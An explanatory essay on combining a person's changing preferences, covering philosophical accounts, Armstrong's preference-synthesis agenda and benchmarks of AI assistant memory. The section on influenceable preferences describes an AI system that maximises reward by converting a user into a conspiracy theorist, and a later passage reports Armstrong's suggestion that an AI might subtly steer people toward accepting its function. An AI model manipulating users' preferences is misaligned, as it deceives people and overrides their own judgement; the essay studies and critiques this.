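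On his own view, an old value lapses if the person is answerable for having given it up. She is answerable if she can still understand and appreciate why she held it, so that it would make sense to ask her why she changed her mind. She need not have changed it deliberately. If she is answerable, the new value counts as her revision of the old one, and others should follow it. Later judgements have this authority even though they are not always better, because taking someone's judgement seriously includes letting her revise it. If dementia has removed that understanding, she has not revised the value. As Dennis McKerlie puts it, the patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". The old value then still counts, alongside whatever she cares about now.

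Forgetting alone is not enough to keep an old value in force. Suppose an accident erases a woman's memories but leaves her otherwise unimpaired. Franklin-Hall thinks her former values no longer bear on her interests, because she can still consider the reasons behind them and make up her own mind. By this test, and contrary to Pettigrew's view, Ruth's preferences at 28 have no authority over her now, whatever she sacrificed for them.

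Franklin-Hall proposes a thought experiment for cases where old values conflict with present concerns. In it, Mr Amato, as he was just before his illness, watches himself in the care home and sympathises with the man he sees. He learns that he is about to take that man's place, and Franklin-Hall asks what he would want. He might ask the staff to keep him dressed in public but not to make a fuss about the rest.

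Jennifer Hawkins defends the opposing view, that something can benefit a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she knew about it. Franklin-Hall objects with the case of Jay, who abandoned his family and has written to his daughter to apologise. She leaves a message forgiving him, but by then he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Her forgiveness still seems good for Jay, because his illness hid what he really cared about. Franklin-Hall thinks the case of someone with dementia is only slightly different.

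Jay's case supports Franklin-Hall's conclusion about Mr Amato less than he suggests. Jay would have been glad of the message if he had recovered, so he still had the attitude that made it good for him, whereas Mr Amato may have no such attitude left. Hawkins could allow for illness and mood without counting values that a person has permanently lost. Franklin-Hall's example of a writer with dementia is stronger. It seems possible to harm her by destroying the manuscript of her last book, even if she no longer remembers or understands it.

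Some people with dementia reject the emphasis on who they used to be. Christine Bryden, who has lived with dementia for many years, writes that she finds meaning in the present moment and not in past events. Franklin-Hall replies that on his view her present concerns count in full, and that a person's having an interest does not always justify others in acting on it. He adds that, except in the most severe cases, others should talk to the person about an old value before concluding that it endures.

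### Aims that discount the future at different rates

Even if a person's preferences never change, her plans can conflict over time when she cares about the future more for some purposes than for others. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent who must either work or play each day. A discount factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each day of delay. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

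| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and again decides to play for just one more day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

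Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves this problem in general. He assumes that the agent follows expected utility theory, both for each aim and overall, and that it is indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good for every aim. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, its overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities for each aim, with fixed weights. Pitis also requires consistency over time, meaning that what the agent prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow. The weighted sum must then have a single discount factor γ. For two aims with weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, this requires

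w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ.

If both aims have some weight, γ₁ and γ₂ must be equal. When they differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can meet all the conditions. (Such a reward is "Markovian".)

The solution is to let the weights depend on what has happened so far. Each day, the agent multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, then on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. It has to remember only one extra number for each aim.

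The drawback is that the first day's preferences then decide everything. Pitis does not want later generations to be stuck with the preferences of their ancestors, so he proposes letting the influence of earlier preferences fade. In one example, the agent's preferences gradually shift over ten days until it values an occasional day of play:

| How strongly earlier preferences persist | What the agent does | Value to the first day's self |
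|---|---|---|
| Fully | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |
| Fading slowly (factor 0.95) | plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.163 |
| Not at all | plays for five days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |

With slow fading, the first day's self loses only about 1 per cent, and the later selves still get their days off. The theorem does not determine how fast the influence should fade, which is an ethical question.

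The same conflict can arise with Pettigrew's weights if each self gives itself extra weight when it decides. The group's verdict would then change over time even if no self changed its ratings. Fernando can be sure of giving to charity only because the pension scheme does not let his retired self cancel.

### Preferences that an AI system can influence

If Ruth used an AI assistant for years, its advice could change what she wants. This creates a further problem, because changing a person's preferences may be the easiest way to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this as a series of steps, each with a state of the world s and a "cognitive state" θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so a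 person can rate the same event differently when their cognitive state changes.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now rates seeing this content at −100, but he will rate it at +100 once he believes in the conspiracies. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, the totals after one, two and three steps are −100, 0 and +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him, even though he does not want this now.

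Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have. Several match the philosophers' answers:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person's at each step | The system converts Bob because he will like the results |
| The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step, because his original view no longer counts |
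| Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| Those of one version chosen as correct | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |

Carroll and colleagues show that an assistant that counts only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence that person. In their example, adapted from Parfit's poet, a man called Derek has the greatest ambition of writing poetry but would hate life as a poet once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, although he would rate every later step at −10.

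They also propose a more cautious rule. A policy, meaning a way for the system to act in each situation, is acceptable only if every version of the person whom the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ.

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of version θ. The system should pick an acceptable policy that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. It could still influence people in ways that all of their versions welcome, as a good maths tutor might.

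The rule often permits no action, because each version of the person has a veto. Bob's present self objects to any conspiracy content, so the only acceptable policy is inaction. The strength of the objection makes no difference. If we apply the rule to the adoption example, the present self's −4 blocks adoption even if the later self's score is +600. Every further version the system could bring about adds another possible veto, even if that version never exists.

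The veto can also keep bad outcomes in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. If Bob believed in the conspiracies and would object to such a conversation, the veto would forbid it.

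Inaction is not neutral either, since Ruth loses the post if her sister leaves the form blank. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what counts as inaction. They also point out that the same numbers can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the situation they represent, so the model alone is not always enough to determine which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such questions.

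Two responses from 2026 try to control the influence instead of forbidding it. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, both at each step and in total. These limits would allow modest influence that the veto rules out. But the size of a change is a poor measure of its harm, since successful therapy may change a person greatly and a small nudge may cost her a lot of money. The baseline also raises the same difficulty as inaction.

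Tomašev and colleagues study assistants that rely on an outdated picture of the user. In their model, V is what the user values and M is the assistant's record of it. At each step the assistant updates its record by

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV,

so the record is a weighted average of the user's past values in which older ones count for less. It differs from Pettigrew's average in leaving out future selves. The assistant's behaviour then pulls the user back towards the record with strength α, while experience pulls her, with strength k, towards the values that suit her current circumstances.

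Suppose those circumstances change at a steady speed v, and leave out the influence of other people. Once the process has settled down, the equations imply that the user's values lag behind her circumstances by

(v ÷ k) × (1 + α ÷ λ).

Without the assistant, the lag would be v ÷ k. If α and λ are equal, the assistant doubles it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that keeping α fixed risks locking people into old values, and that a more adaptive approach may be better. Their equations and simulations assume this backward pull, so they do not show that real assistants exert it.

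One could also raise λ in the formula so that the record keeps up with the user. At λ = 0.1, about half of the record's weight falls on the latest seven observations, while at λ = 0.5, half falls on the latest one. An assistant with the higher setting would quickly notice that Ruth's priorities had changed after she had children, but it would also conclude after one bad week that she wanted to go part-time.

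## Can preferences about preferences settle how the rest are combined?

Suppose Ruth once told her sister that she did not want tiredness to run her life. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how much weight they should get. If it counts, her sister can give less weight to what Ruth says after bad weeks, and that weighting will come from Ruth herself.

The best-known account of preferences about preferences is by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he imagines two drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. Each wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to be moved by his desire to refrain. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire moves him.

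A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting to act on it. An unwilling addict, by contrast, wants his desire to refrain from taking the drug to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this kind of desire a second-order volition. By forming it, the addict identifies with his desire to refrain, so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will.

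Frankfurt's account of free will suggests a way of summarising preferences, though he did not offer it as one. Both addicts take the drug every time, so the ranking that best fits their choices puts the drug first for both. If we go by second-order volitions instead, the unwilling addict's ranking puts refraining first.

### Why should the higher desire win?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is just another desire. Adding it to a conflict increases the number of competing desires but gives none of them special status. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins. If a third-order desire has to settle the conflict, the same problem arises for third-order desires, and so on.

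Ruth's meta-preferences could easily conflict. After a good week she doesn't want tiredness to determine her decisions, but after a bad week she may wish that ambition didn't determine them. Her sister then has to reconcile these meta-preferences as well as the conflicting preferences she started with.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that a person's decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go on to higher orders. Adrian Piper adds that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains, because an unresolved matter stays unresolved when someone stops thinking about it.

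According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt later explained identification as a kind of decision and compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures several times can reasonably stop if she expects further checks to give the same answer. This is a better reply, but it works only if the person has grounds for that expectation. Ruth's sister can look for such grounds by asking Ruth, when Ruth is tired, whether she still objects to decisions she makes in that state.

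Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* discusses a still later version, in which identification requires only that the person be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no urge to change it. This requires no further desire, so the regress stops. But a person may also have no urge to change a desire because she is exhausted or has given up, and it is unclear why that should give the desire authority.

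Watson thinks, contrary to Frankfurt, that people usually first ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only then want the corresponding desire to move them. On this view, part of Watson's wider account of valuing, a meta-preference gets its authority from the reasons behind it. Ruth has a good reason to object to decisions she makes when tired, since her tiredness will pass and the post will last for years. Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, and a capricious one would give her sister no reason to discount anything.

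### Why behaviour is not enough

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong gives meta-preferences a smaller role in his proposal, where they adjust the weights of other preferences but need not overrule them. The proposal starts from a problem with inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this problem precisely in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

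Suppose an observer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation. Call this the agent's policy, π. The observer tries to explain it with a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a "planner" p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's errors and biases. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the player with the better cards wins. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, although they attribute opposite preferences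 to her.

In practice we would watch Alice in other situations. If she also called after seeing that Bob's cards were weak, most people would conclude that she wanted the money, but her behaviour would also fit her wanting to lose and being terrible at it. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R together fit an agent's behaviour, so does the pair (−p, −R). The agent in the second pair wants the opposite, but −p acts on any reward function as p would act on its negative, so the two reversals cancel out. Observing more behaviour can't distinguish the two pairs, because they predict the same actions in every situation.

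An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The reversed pair is hardly any longer than the original, since it needs only two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are shorter still:

- The agent wants nothing and simply acts as it does.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and always succeeds.
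- The agent wants to avoid whatever it does, and always fails.

Each of these is only slightly longer than a description of the policy. No explanation that fits the policy can be much shorter than that description, because one can compute the policy from the explanation. A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, since it must specify details such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and how much it shifts what they will pay for wine.

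Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are near the minimum length if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer. Even if the conjecture is false, we still cannot use simplicity to distinguish a realistic explanation from its reverse.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which behaviour alone cannot supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. Ruth's sister assumes Ruth is not trying to ruin her own career. She is surely right, but she did not learn this from Ruth's choices alone.

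### Armstrong's proposal

Alice's motives would be easier to identify if we could see how she reached her decision. She is probably after the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, but not if she judges by Bob's manner and calls when she expects to lose. In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models. He explains in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) that a person's preference at a given moment is whatever she represents to herself as the better option, even if she says or does something else. Armstrong acknowledges that this is itself a normative assumption.

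The aim is a single utility function for one person at one time. The method has six steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences. A partial preference compares a few situations, usually two, that differ in one respect, and leaves out nearly everything else. Someone who would like a friend to come to the cinema is thinking of the film, herself and the friend, and not of the rest of the world.
2. Ask brief hypothetical questions to find preferences that she is not thinking about at the moment. The questions must be short, because a long description could talk her into an answer.
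3. Give each partial preference a weight according to its strength. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations get less.
4. Group similar preferences and extend them to new cases. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere.
5. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights. Each may refer only to preferences at lower levels, so the process starts at the top and works down.
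6. Put the results on a common scale and add them up.

The sum has the same form as Pettigrew's formula for a group of selves, with one person's current preferences in place of her past, present and future selves.

By default, Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity differently from preferences about the world, because he considers identity preferences more fragile. Ruth's wish to be an attentive mother is about her identity, while her wish that patients get good care is about the world. The method can give most weight to whichever identity preference is least satisfied, instead of adding them together, so that a large gain on one does not make up for the loss of another.

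He wants a utility function mainly because it is stable. Someone with inconsistent preferences can lose value pointlessly, as the stamp collector does, and is then under pressure to change those preferences in ways that nobody controls. But he does not want people to refine their preferences all the way to reflective equilibrium, where all of a person's preferences agree with each other. A person can reach that state very easily by caring about almost nothing, and he thinks the risk of losing something valuable on the way outweighs the gain in elegance.

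### When a meta-preference changes the choice

Suppose Ruth gets a bonus and can either keep it or give it to a hospice. Her preference for keeping the money has weight 3, and her preference for giving it away has weight 2. She also wants to be more generous, and this meta-preference multiplies the weight of giving. She should give the whole bonus away only if the multiplier is above 1.5.

| Effect of the meta-preference | Weight of giving | If she must keep all or give all | Best share to give if she can divide it |
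|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | keep | 31% |
| Raises giving by a fifth | 2.4 | keep | 39% |
| Doubles giving | 4.0 | give | 64% |

The last column assumes that each extra pound matters less than the one before, both for keeping and for giving. The figures treat the value of an amount as proportional to its square root. Armstrong says that compromises will emerge naturally from a weighted sum, and with this assumption they do. If every pound mattered equally, the sum would be highest for keeping everything or giving everything, unless the weights were equal.

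Raising giving by a fifth never changes the all-or-nothing choice, but Ruth's wish to be generous may still be sincere. It may be weak, while her wish for a new roof is strong. In Frankfurt's terms, Ruth sides with generosity if she wants it to be what moves her, however weak that wish is. Armstrong would still choose the roof, because her wish for it is stronger.

### Meta-preferences that refer to themselves

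Some meta-preferences apply to themselves. Suppose someone thinks that simple principles should get 50 per cent more weight. That is itself a simple principle, so if she keeps applying it to itself, its weight grows from 1 to 1.5, then to 2.25, and so on without limit. If she thinks instead that simple principles should get no weight, her principle removes its own weight, but once it has no weight, it no longer gives her a reason to remove it.

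Armstrong's ordering by level excludes such cases, and he lists them among the problems his agenda leaves open. But one person can hold conflicting meta-preferences, and then there may be no natural order for applying them. After a bad week, Ruth might say that her dislike of tired decisions comes only from her ambition. After a good week, she might say that her distrust of ambition comes only from tiredness. Each meta-preference would reduce the weight of the other, and someone would have to decide which to apply first.

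People also tend to reject values that others impose on them. If an AI system told Ruth what she really wanted, she might well reject it because a machine had said it. Armstrong thinks almost everyone has a weak preference of this kind. He suggests involving people in constructing the function. He also suggests that, if the function were safe enough, an AI system might subtly steer people towards accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less. Steering people would also change the preferences that the function is supposed to represent.

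### What the questions do to the answers

Brief questions can still influence the answers. The two versions of the disease problem are each only a few sentences long, and the questions from Ruth's manager and her sister are even shorter. The method would count both of Ruth's answers as partial preferences and combine them, so the result would depend on how many questions used each wording, as it does with the ranking that needs the fewest swaps.

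Answers about meta-preferences can also be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. They also cite a study in which some participants changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. If meta-preferences vary like this, using them to resolve variation in ordinary preferences could add more variation.

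In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner objects more strongly to relying on preferences about preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI system carried them out, so Steiner trusts the system less with each added level of meta-reasoning. For example, someone may sincerely say that only consistent preferences should count without realising how many of her own would be discarded.

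Steiner also suspects that most of the difficulty is hidden in finding the partial preferences. To do this, a system has to recognise the mental model behind each answer, which may already require a good general understanding of how people think. Finally, Steiner thinks too much of the proposal is designed by hand. In image recognition, researchers long tried to specify the useful features themselves, but large models with a lot of computing power did better by learning them. The comparison is limited because people can check whether a picture shows a cat, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system has found someone's preferences. A model that learns preferences from behaviour therefore still needs additional assumptions.

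### The choices left to the designer

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot considers it bad for objects to move further along the belt. It has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere, so the method sets the average value of both to zero. If each of three steps along the belt lowers an egg's value by one point, eggs at the four positions get the values 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The robot therefore gains from leaving an egg at the start of the belt, although none of its preferences favour this. Armstrong admits that the values are odd and that no one using common sense would make them positive.

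The robot has a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter, which happens to remove the problem. In this model, meta-preferences add to or subtract from weights instead of multiplying them, and that choice can matter a great deal. If Ruth's wish for generosity adds 2 to the weight of giving, that weight doubles from 2 to 4. But if the weight had started at 0.2, adding 2 would have made it eleven times as large.

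People can also have preferences about the method. Armstrong's robot prefers that a weight count for less if it varies a lot from one question to the next, so it subtracts the standard deviation from each weight. Suppose Ruth shares this preference, her weight for keeping the bonus averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and her weight for giving averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The adjusted weights are 1.5 and 1.8, so giving wins. But Armstrong combines this result with that of the standard method, which favours keeping by a full point. Giving then wins only if Ruth's preference about the method has more than 3.3 times the weight that the designer gave to the standard method, and Ruth's preferences don't determine the designer's weight.

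Armstrong hopes that these choices will not matter much, because any reasonable version should avoid disasters. For example, nearly everyone strongly prefers that humanity survive, so a function that includes this preference is unlikely to favour extinction. This argument is reasonable for extreme outcomes, but it does not help with close decisions. Neither answer to the department post would be a disaster, so small differences in method could determine which answer Ruth's sister ticks.

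Extending preferences to new cases leaves even more undecided. If a purple cube arrives, the robot's existing preferences allow it to ignore the cube, treat it as partly a red cube, or put it in a new bin between the other two. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, gave a harder example in a comment on the agenda. Someone who values happy experiences may have no idea how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system has any. Dai considered this a very hard philosophical problem and doubted that standard machine learning could solve it. He suggested studying how people extend their concepts when they do philosophy, so that an AI system could learn to do the same. Armstrong agreed that the machine learning of 2019 could not solve the problem, but placed the difficulty in an earlier part of the method, where the system works out what a person's concepts refer to.

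### A function that Armstrong constructs

Armstrong says that his method constructs the utility function rather than discovering it. He replies to philosophers who believe there is one correct set of values that none of them has an effective way to find it, and that building an AI system on the assumption that such a set exists would be dangerous. When a reader argued that people have no "actual preferences" against which a system could check its result, Armstrong said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising the function instead of learning it.

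The result can still be better or worse. If Ruth wants a job only because she wrongly believes it comes with free evenings, the method should count her wish for free evenings and not her wish for that job. It would not correct her values as it corrects her mistaken beliefs, so the function for a cruel person would also be cruel. Armstrong also allows people to reject a finished function for reasons the method did not capture. But if two functions respect Ruth's preferences and meta-preferences but disagree about the department post, he identifies no further fact about Ruth that would make one of them correct.

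Armstrong continued with smaller models for a time. In *Toy model #6*, he made rationality an explicit way of resolving conflicts between partial preferences, whereas the agenda had included it among the meta-preferences. By the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, his main topic was how to keep using a concept when the theory behind it breaks down. Physicists, for example, still speak of energy after relativity, although they no longer mean quite the same thing by it. This work addresses the difficulty that people have no preferences about situations they have never considered, which Dai had raised and Armstrong had called the hardest in 2019. A solution would help an AI system apply Ruth's idea of a good life to circumstances she has never imagined, but her conflicting answers about the department post would still need weights.

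## How do AI assistants condense what they remember of a user's preferences?

Memory systems for AI assistants have to weigh conflicting answers too, but they usually produce notes in plain language instead of a utility function. Suppose Ruth has talked to an assistant for two years. The language model that writes its replies does not retain these conversations, so another part of the system has to supply the relevant facts about her with each request. It could supply the whole record, but the model would then have to process far more text. In *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), supplying a user's full history took about 410,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per request, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 for condensed memories.

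### Four designs

The simplest condensed design retrieves pieces of the record that resemble the request. The system cuts the record into pieces and converts each one into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts Ruth's request in the same way, then passes the closest pieces to the model. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that passed on up to eight pieces of 512 tokens each. Retrieval doesn't resolve conflicts in advance, so the model can receive pieces that contradict each other.

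Another design keeps a summary that a model rewrites whenever new records arrive. The model receives the old summary and the new records, with instructions to keep what still holds, change what the new records contradict, and add anything new. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the new summary replaces the old one and is limited to about 4,096 tokens. If Ruth says she wants to go part-time, the next summary may no longer show that she once wanted to run the department.

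Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, propose writing each belief about the user as a record with four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations it applies to) and its status. The status shows whether the claim is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted, which means that the user asked the assistant to stop using it. An order for oat milk, for example, might apply to one delivery only. One of Ruth's records might look like this:

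wants to run the department | evidence: seven conversations, mostly after good weeks | scope: career | status: active

A summary that stated only the claim would leave out the good weeks, which her sister most needs to know about. HabitusMem uses a language model to write these records. The model rereads the raw record for each request and writes down only what is relevant to it, so it produces no single representative preference. Ruth would get one set of beliefs when she asked about dinner and another when she asked about jobs.

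In *To Memories and Beyond*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose ChronoProfiler, which builds a list of facts and preferences from the user's history and scores each item for stability over time. The assistant's model receives the items with their scores, as a guide to which items to rely on when they conflict.

### How fast should old answers fade?

Suppose Ruth's assistant has ten records about options A and B. The seven oldest favour A and the latest three favour B. One way to weigh them, as in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, is to give the latest record the most weight (here 1) and multiply the weight by a fixed factor for each step back:

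| Factor | Total for A | Total for B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 7.00 | 3.00 | A |
| 0.9 | 3.80 | 2.71 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | B |

The result switches at a factor of about 0.835, so the right factor depends on how long a preference is likely to last. A low factor suits a delivery address, which is useless once the user has moved, and a high one suits a lifelong taste in food. Using a single factor for all preferences will therefore get some of them wrong. No factor accounts for the possibility that all three recent answers came from the same bad week.

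Lu and colleagues describe the ideal memory in terms of probability, which shows where the same assumption enters. Let z be the user's current state (preferences, circumstances and constraints), z′ the state before the latest interaction, and o that interaction. The assistant's belief b should follow the rule

new b(z) ∝ P(o given z) × Σ P(z given z′) · old b(z′),

where the sum runs over all possible earlier states. (Lu and colleagues write it as an integral.) The term P(z given z′) says how likely the user is to have changed from one state to another. If change is unlikely, old evidence keeps most of its force. HabitusMem does not calculate these probabilities. Its writer learns from example records, so whatever it assumes about change is implicit in its training.

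ChronoProfiler makes its assumptions explicit. For each item, it records the number of mentions n and the dates of the first and last mention, and calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

support = 1 − exp(−n ÷ τₛ)

duration = 1 − exp(−(last − first) ÷ τ_d)

recency = exp(−(now − last) ÷ τᵣ)

The constants τₛ, τ_d and τᵣ determine how quickly each score rises or falls. For example, let them be five mentions, 12 months and 6 months. Suppose Ruth mentioned seven times over 24 months that she wanted to run the department, most recently six months ago. She has mentioned three times over the past two months that she wants to go part-time, most recently today.

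| | Support | Duration | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the department | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Go part-time | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The system calculates the stability score as a weighted average of the three scores, then rescales it so that the user's items run from 0 to 1. It gives the most weight to the score that varies most across the user's items, because a score that is nearly the same for every item does little to distinguish them. If Ruth's profile held only these two items, duration would get 65 per cent of the weight, and before rescaling, running the department would score 0.72 and the other item 0.40.

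We can now add eight items about food and travel. Ruth mentioned each of them six times over 20 months, but she last mentioned four of them today and the other four 28 months ago. Recency then gets 90 per cent of the weight, and going part-time wins by 0.92 to 0.42, although nothing Ruth said about her job has changed. This is the same problem of irrelevant options that affected the methods for putting moods on one scale.

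### Which designs work better?

Chen and colleagues tested assistants on 819 tasks, such as ordering food or booking a hotel, for 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences in total. Between tasks, the assistants received new conversations and records of the user's behaviour, some of which showed that a preference had changed. About 20 per cent of the recorded behaviour was noise that the researchers had deliberately added. Each model attempted every task four times.

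The rewritten summary beat retrieval for most models, usually by a few percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score in the test, scored 45 per cent with the summary, 43 with retrieval and 50 with the full history.

In one case where retrieval failed, a user asked for a Cantonese sweet soup. Her earlier conversations showed that she loved durian and wanted deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3. Retrieval selected the pieces of those conversations that resembled a request for dessert, so it found her love of durian but missed the rule about ratings. With those pieces, the assistant ordered durian soup from a shop rated 4.0. With the summary, which had kept the rule, it chose a shop rated 5.0.

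Even when the researchers gave the assistants a correct list of the user's preferences, Claude models averaged only 51 per cent.

Lu and colleagues compared their own design with the others on a version of the test with 771 tasks. The table gives percentages for two models in the role of assistant:

| Memory | Qwen: average score | Qwen: succeeded all four times | DeepSeek: average score | DeepSeek: succeeded all four times |
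|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| Retrieval | 28.6 | 8.6 | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Rewritten summary | 31.4 | 7.0 | 31.2 | 8.7 |
| HabitusMem | 32.9 | 13.1 | 35.7 | 12.8 |
| Full history | 33.8 | 13.0 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
| Correct list of preferences | 33.3 | 11.9 | 38.4 | 15.7 |

Among the condensed memories, HabitusMem had the best average results, and its advantage was larger for tasks on which the assistant had to succeed every time. Lu and colleagues suggest that an assistant given a summary has to work out the user's choice again on each attempt, which is unnecessary when the record states the choice.

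The fields for evidence, scope and status contributed little to this result. When the researchers retrained the system to write plain bullet points without them, the averages fell only from 32.9 to 32.5 and from 35.7 to 33.2. Letting the writer see the request mattered more. In a separate test with 5,000 multiple-choice questions, hiding the request from the writer cut Qwen's accuracy from 54 to about 40 per cent.

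### Which preferences last, and when do they matter?

How fast old answers should fade depends on how preferences usually change. Jiang and colleagues studied this with more than a million records of what people viewed, liked or skipped on social media. From these they built 200 users with 30 days of activity each, and traced 1,554 sustained trajectories of a user's interest in a topic:

| Type | Share | What happened |
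|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | The user kept returning to the topic |
| Diminishing | 13% | The interest faded |
| Emerging | 8% | A new interest grew |
| Bursty | 1% | The interest rose sharply and soon ended |

An assistant that lets older memories fade slowly can represent reinforced interests well, but it would be late to detect emerging and diminishing ones. Faster fading would help it detect these sooner, but it might mistake a brief burst of activity for a lasting new interest, because the two look the same early on.

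These shares may not hold for individuals. The underlying dataset protects privacy by pooling the records of about ten people with similar interests and drawing each artificial user from the pool, so some apparent changes of interest may come from mixing people. Thirty days is also too short to show a change like Ruth's between the ages of 28 and 41.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether assistants stop using a preference that has expired, such as an interest in planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated preference in 26 per cent of answers when its memory was a rewritten summary, and in 51 per cent when it used Mem0, a commercial system that stores short facts with their dates. Mem0 retrieves the facts that most closely match the topic of a request, and these can be out of date.

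Each time an assistant rewrites its summary, it can lose facts. When summaries were limited to 2,048 tokens, 63 per cent of the facts survived in some wording, compared with 91 per cent at 8,192 tokens. But the larger summaries improved the answers only slightly, so lost facts were probably not the main problem.

A preference can also be current but irrelevant. Someone who likes music with a strong rhythm probably does not want it when asking for something to fall asleep to. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) collected 953 cases, each pairing a stored preference with a request. Annotators decided whether an assistant should ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer.

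When the annotators' answer was "ignore", other people agreed in 86 per cent of cases. Four models agreed in 6 to 38 per cent, and GPT-5 in 12 per cent. Newer models seem better at this. On a different measure, in PersonaMem-v3, they scored 75 to 87 per cent for leaving irrelevant preferences out of answers to general questions.

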